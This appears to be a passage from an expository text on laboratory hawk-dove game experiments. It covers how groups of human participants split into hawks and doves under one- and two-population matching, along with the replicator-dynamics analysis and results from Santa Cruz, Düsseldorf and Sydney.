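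With two populations, the hawk share first jumped to two thirds or more, then began to fall after 10 or 15 seconds. Oprea and colleagues suggest that students were carrying on a vendetta, playing hawk at their own expense to hurt the other side. Self-interest explains some of the rise, because hawk pays 1.5 more than dove at the random start, when about half of everyone's opponents are hawks. But the jump was sharpest in the later periods, even though the incentive at the start was the same in every period.

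### Which group became the hawks

Oprea and colleagues looked at the 72 two-population periods that followed another period under the same rule. In 71 of them, one group finished with more than two thirds hawks and the other with fewer than two thirds. In the remaining period, the groups narrowly missed this split.

The replicator equation predicts that the group with more hawks at the start will become the hawks. The random starting actions gave one group more hawks than the other in 58 of the periods, and that group became the hawks in 35 of them. The previous period's outcome mattered more. When the random start favoured the group that had just been the hawks, that group kept the role in 23 of 27 cases. When it favoured the other group, the roles reversed in only 12 of 31.

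In 11 of those 12 reversals, the random start put one group above two thirds hawks and the other below. From there, as with the buyers and sellers, the groups separate under any process in which the better-paid action spreads. If both groups start on the same side of two thirds, the outcome depends on how quickly each group responds, and the students' habits from the previous period seem to have determined it. These habits must have been individual, because the students didn't know who was in their group.

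Each group kept the same members throughout a session, and the groups' behavior differed widely only when they played each other. This suggests that having more aggressive people in one group did not cause the difference.

### What individuals did

If every student had played hawk at random with probability 2/3, each would have spent about 80 seconds of every period as a hawk. Few behaved this way. Oprea and colleagues define a specialist as a student who spends at least 80 per cent of a period on one action. In the last five periods under one-population matching, half of those who mostly played hawk were specialists, and a third spent at least 90 per cent of their time playing hawk. With two populations, the proportion of specialists in this group rose to two thirds, and the proportion above the 90 per cent threshold rose to half.

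Students who mostly played dove were less consistent. Under one-population matching, the median student in this group played dove less than 65 per cent of the time. Overall, about half the students specialised and the others kept switching, but the population's hawk share was still close to h*.

Students in a group this small also have a strict incentive to specialise, because nobody plays against themselves. If 8 of 12 students are hawks, every student would earn less by switching. Each hawk faces 7 hawks and 4 doves, earns about 5.5, and would earn 5.2 as a dove. Each dove faces 8 hawks and 3 doves, earns about 4.6, and would earn 4.1 as a hawk.

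These differences were small, though, and at any moment only about 60 per cent of students under one-population matching were playing the action with the higher payoff. With two populations this rose to about 80 per cent, as mistakes reduced payoffs by more.

### Why the groups did not separate completely

At the end of a two-population period, about 88 per cent of the more hawkish group played hawk, compared with about 28 per cent of the other group. In groups of six, that usually means one dove in the first group and one or two hawks in the second.

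Self-interest explains part of this imbalance. The more hawkish group faced 28 per cent hawks, so the payoff from playing hawk was 3.5 higher than from playing dove. The other group faced 88 per cent hawks, and its payoff from playing dove was only 1.9 higher than from playing hawk. The length of the period probably mattered too, because the gap was still growing when it ended.

Some students may also have held out for the better role. Each student in a group of doves earns 3, but would earn 15 if the roles were reversed. One student can't reverse them alone, because at least five of the six must play hawk before dove becomes the other side's better reply. Until then, each student who plays hawk loses money by it. Later experiments by Volker Benndorf, Ismael Martínez-Martínez and Hans-Theo Normann, with longer periods and larger groups, offer some evidence of holding out.

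### When opponents come from both groups

Many people deal with both their own group and another. The economist George Mailath gives the example of traders who bargain sometimes with people from their own village and sometimes with visitors. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) let a player meet a member of the other group with probability k and a member of their own group otherwise. The player has to use the same action against both. One-population matching is k = 0, and two-population matching is k = 1.

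Let x and y be the shares of hawks in the two groups. A member of the first group meets a hawk with probability (1 − k)x + ky, so with the traders' payoffs hawk's advantage there is

6 − 9((1 − k)x + ky).

For the second group, x and y change places. Both advantages are zero when x and y are 2/3, whatever k is. To find out whether this mixed state is stable, let u and v be the small distances of x and y from 2/3. The replicator equation for each group then gives

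du/dt = −2((1 − k)u + kv)

dv/dt = −2((1 − k)v + ku).

Adding these shows that u + v shrinks at a rate of 2, so the overall share of hawks always returns to 2/3. Subtracting them shows that the difference u − v shrinks at a rate of 2(1 − 2k) if k is below 1/2, and grows at a rate of 2(2k − 1) if k is above it. The mixed state is therefore stable only when players meet their own group more often than the other. In that case, a group with too many hawks suffers most from its own aggression, so its members switch to dove. When players mostly meet the other group, that group suffers more and its members switch to dove instead.

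Now suppose the first group is all hawks and the second all doves. A hawk meets another hawk with probability 1 − k and has no reason to switch if this is below 2/3, that is, if k is above 1/3. A dove meets a hawk with probability k and has no reason to switch if k is above 2/3. Both conditions hold when k is above 2/3, so complete separation is stable in that range.

For k between 1/2 and 2/3, the first group can still be all hawks, but the doves don't meet hawks often enough to remain all doves. Hawks spread among them until the chance of meeting a hawk, k + (1 − k)y, reaches 2/3, which happens when

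y = (2 − 3k)/(3(1 − k)).

At k = 0.6, y is 1/6. Members of the first group then meet a hawk half the time, so hawk is still their better action. As k falls towards 1/2, y rises to 1/3. The gap between the groups therefore closes abruptly, from two thirds just above k = 1/2 to zero just below it.

For other payoffs, the lower limit is still 1/2 and the upper limit is the larger of h* and 1 − h*. If h* is below 1/2, the uniform group in the middle range consists of doves.

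### From mixing to separation in Düsseldorf

Benndorf and colleagues tested this with 144 people at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, in six sessions of two groups of 12. Each session used six values of k in a varying order, with 210 seconds and newly drawn groups for each value. The table shows the gap between the groups' hawk shares in the last minute.

| k | Predicted gap | Gap found |
|---|---|---|
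| **0, 0.2 and 0.4** | 0 | between 0 and 0.13 |
| **0.6** | 0.83 | 0.29 on average, from 0.13 to 0.65 |
| **0.8** | 1 | between 0.70 and 0.95, except for one session at 0.45 |
| **1** | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The gap grew from k = 0.4 to 0.6, and again from 0.6 to 0.8, in all six sessions. The result at k = 1 supports the Santa Cruz experiment and goes further, with nearly complete separation. Almost everyone in the more hawkish group played hawk, and most departures from full separation came from the doves. Benndorf and colleagues think some doves saw that their group was heading for the lowest payoff and tried to reverse the roles. At k = 0.8, the more hawkish group changed several times in some sessions, which fits this explanation.

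The theory's predictions were least accurate at k = 0.6, where three sessions barely left the mixed state. This may be because differences between the groups grow more slowly at that value, which gives other influences on the students' choices more chance to interfere. In the equations, a difference near the mixed state grows at a rate of 0.4 when k is 0.6, compared with 2 when k is 1. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later extended the model to all symmetric games with two actions, ran experiments on 48 variants, and found that play ended further from the predicted state when the pull towards it was weaker.

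The students also played hawk less than predicted. For k of 0.4 or less, the average was 58 per cent instead of 67. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk–Dove Game*, trace both this and the weak separation at k = 0.6 to mistakes. In their model, a student who reconsiders chooses hawk with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λa)),

where a is hawk's current advantage and λ measures how reliably people pick the better action. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they hardly ever make a mistake. Mistakes draw the mixed state towards one half and keep the groups closer together, so both errors have the direction the model predicts.

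The sizes fit less well. The single λ that best fits all their data is 2.51, which implies about 64 per cent hawks in the mixed state. To get 58 per cent, λ must fall to about 0.45, but players would then make so many mistakes that the groups would stay mixed even at k = 1. Something else must have made these students reluctant to play hawk. It could be risk aversion, since hawk's payoff varies more than dove's, or a wish for the equal outcome of 9 each. But the Santa Cruz students, who had the same payoffs, showed no such reluctance.

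### Coloured labels and unequal groups

In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) let people see their opponent's group before choosing, whereas the Düsseldorf students had to treat both groups alike. They recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, to play a game with T = 2, R = 1, S = 0 and P = −2, where h* is 1/3. Everyone played 32 rounds against changing, anonymous opponents. In three quarters of the sessions, each player had a randomly assigned red or blue label that opponents could see.

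The colour labels did not affect the payoffs, but a convention developed in which players of one colour earned more than players of the other. The researchers also had people play a version with a third, cooperative action, which paid 3 each if both chose it. This action isn't part of any equilibrium, because a hawk earns 4 against it. Even so, players whose colour was disadvantaged by the convention cooperated with one another most of the time, while players of the other colour did not. Being disadvantaged by an arbitrary rule seems to have affected how people treated each other in the new game.

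Unequal payoffs may be one reason two groups find it hard to settle on a pure equilibrium. In an experiment by Blázquez de Paz and Bigoni, two groups reached efficient outcomes more often when they were unequal from the start. The researchers expected this because the initial inequality made some equilibria fairer than others and meant that the weaker group lost less when coordination failed.

### Slower experiments and what players could see

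Earlier experiments gave the theory much weaker support. According to Oprea and colleagues, John Van Huyck and co-workers reported in 1995 on a three-action game that contained something like hawk-dove. In at most 70 rounds, they found no convergence with one population and only weak evidence of it with two. Daniel Friedman, later one of the Santa Cruz team, reported in 1996 on runs of 10 to 16 rounds. With one population, play came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven eighths of cases, but within one player in fewer than a third. With two populations, it stayed within two players of the mixed state in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent.

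Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, summarise more than 300 such runs of various games. Play settled faster when everyone received the average payoff against all opponents instead of meeting one at random, and when the screen showed what the other players had chosen in earlier rounds. Some players consistently chose hawk and others dove, as in the later experiments. Bouchez and Friedman left out groups smaller than six, in which people more often gave up some of their own payoff to raise the group's. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, tested equilibrium selection by using control theory to alter how play adjusts. Both the equilibrium people reached and how fast they reached it agreed with evolutionary theory.

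The Santa Cruz and Düsseldorf experiments had all the conditions that help play to settle, and time for many more changes of action. Arigapudi and colleagues argue that this setup favours the pure equilibria, because each participant saw the exact payoff of each action. The screen Oprea and colleagues describe, however, showed students their own current payoff, the payoff table, and the average choices and payoffs of their opponents. A student would have had to work out the other action's payoff, or switch to that action and see it at once.

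Accurate information doesn't guarantee good choices. Arigapudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Stephenson on a different game, in which 10 to 20 per cent of participants switched to a worse strategy despite seeing the exact payoffs. But accurate information does rule out errors from judging by a few dealings, which could keep house buyers and sellers in a mixed state. Arigapudi and Heller's *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* develops the theory of how such a state can last when people judge by the payoffs from a few trials.

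In some of Friedman's two-population runs, players met only one opponent per round and had no record of past play. Most of the two-population runs stayed near the mixed state, but none lasted more than 16 rounds. Bouchez and Friedman suspect that in many runs where play seemed to rest at an unstable mixed equilibrium, it was slowly moving away.
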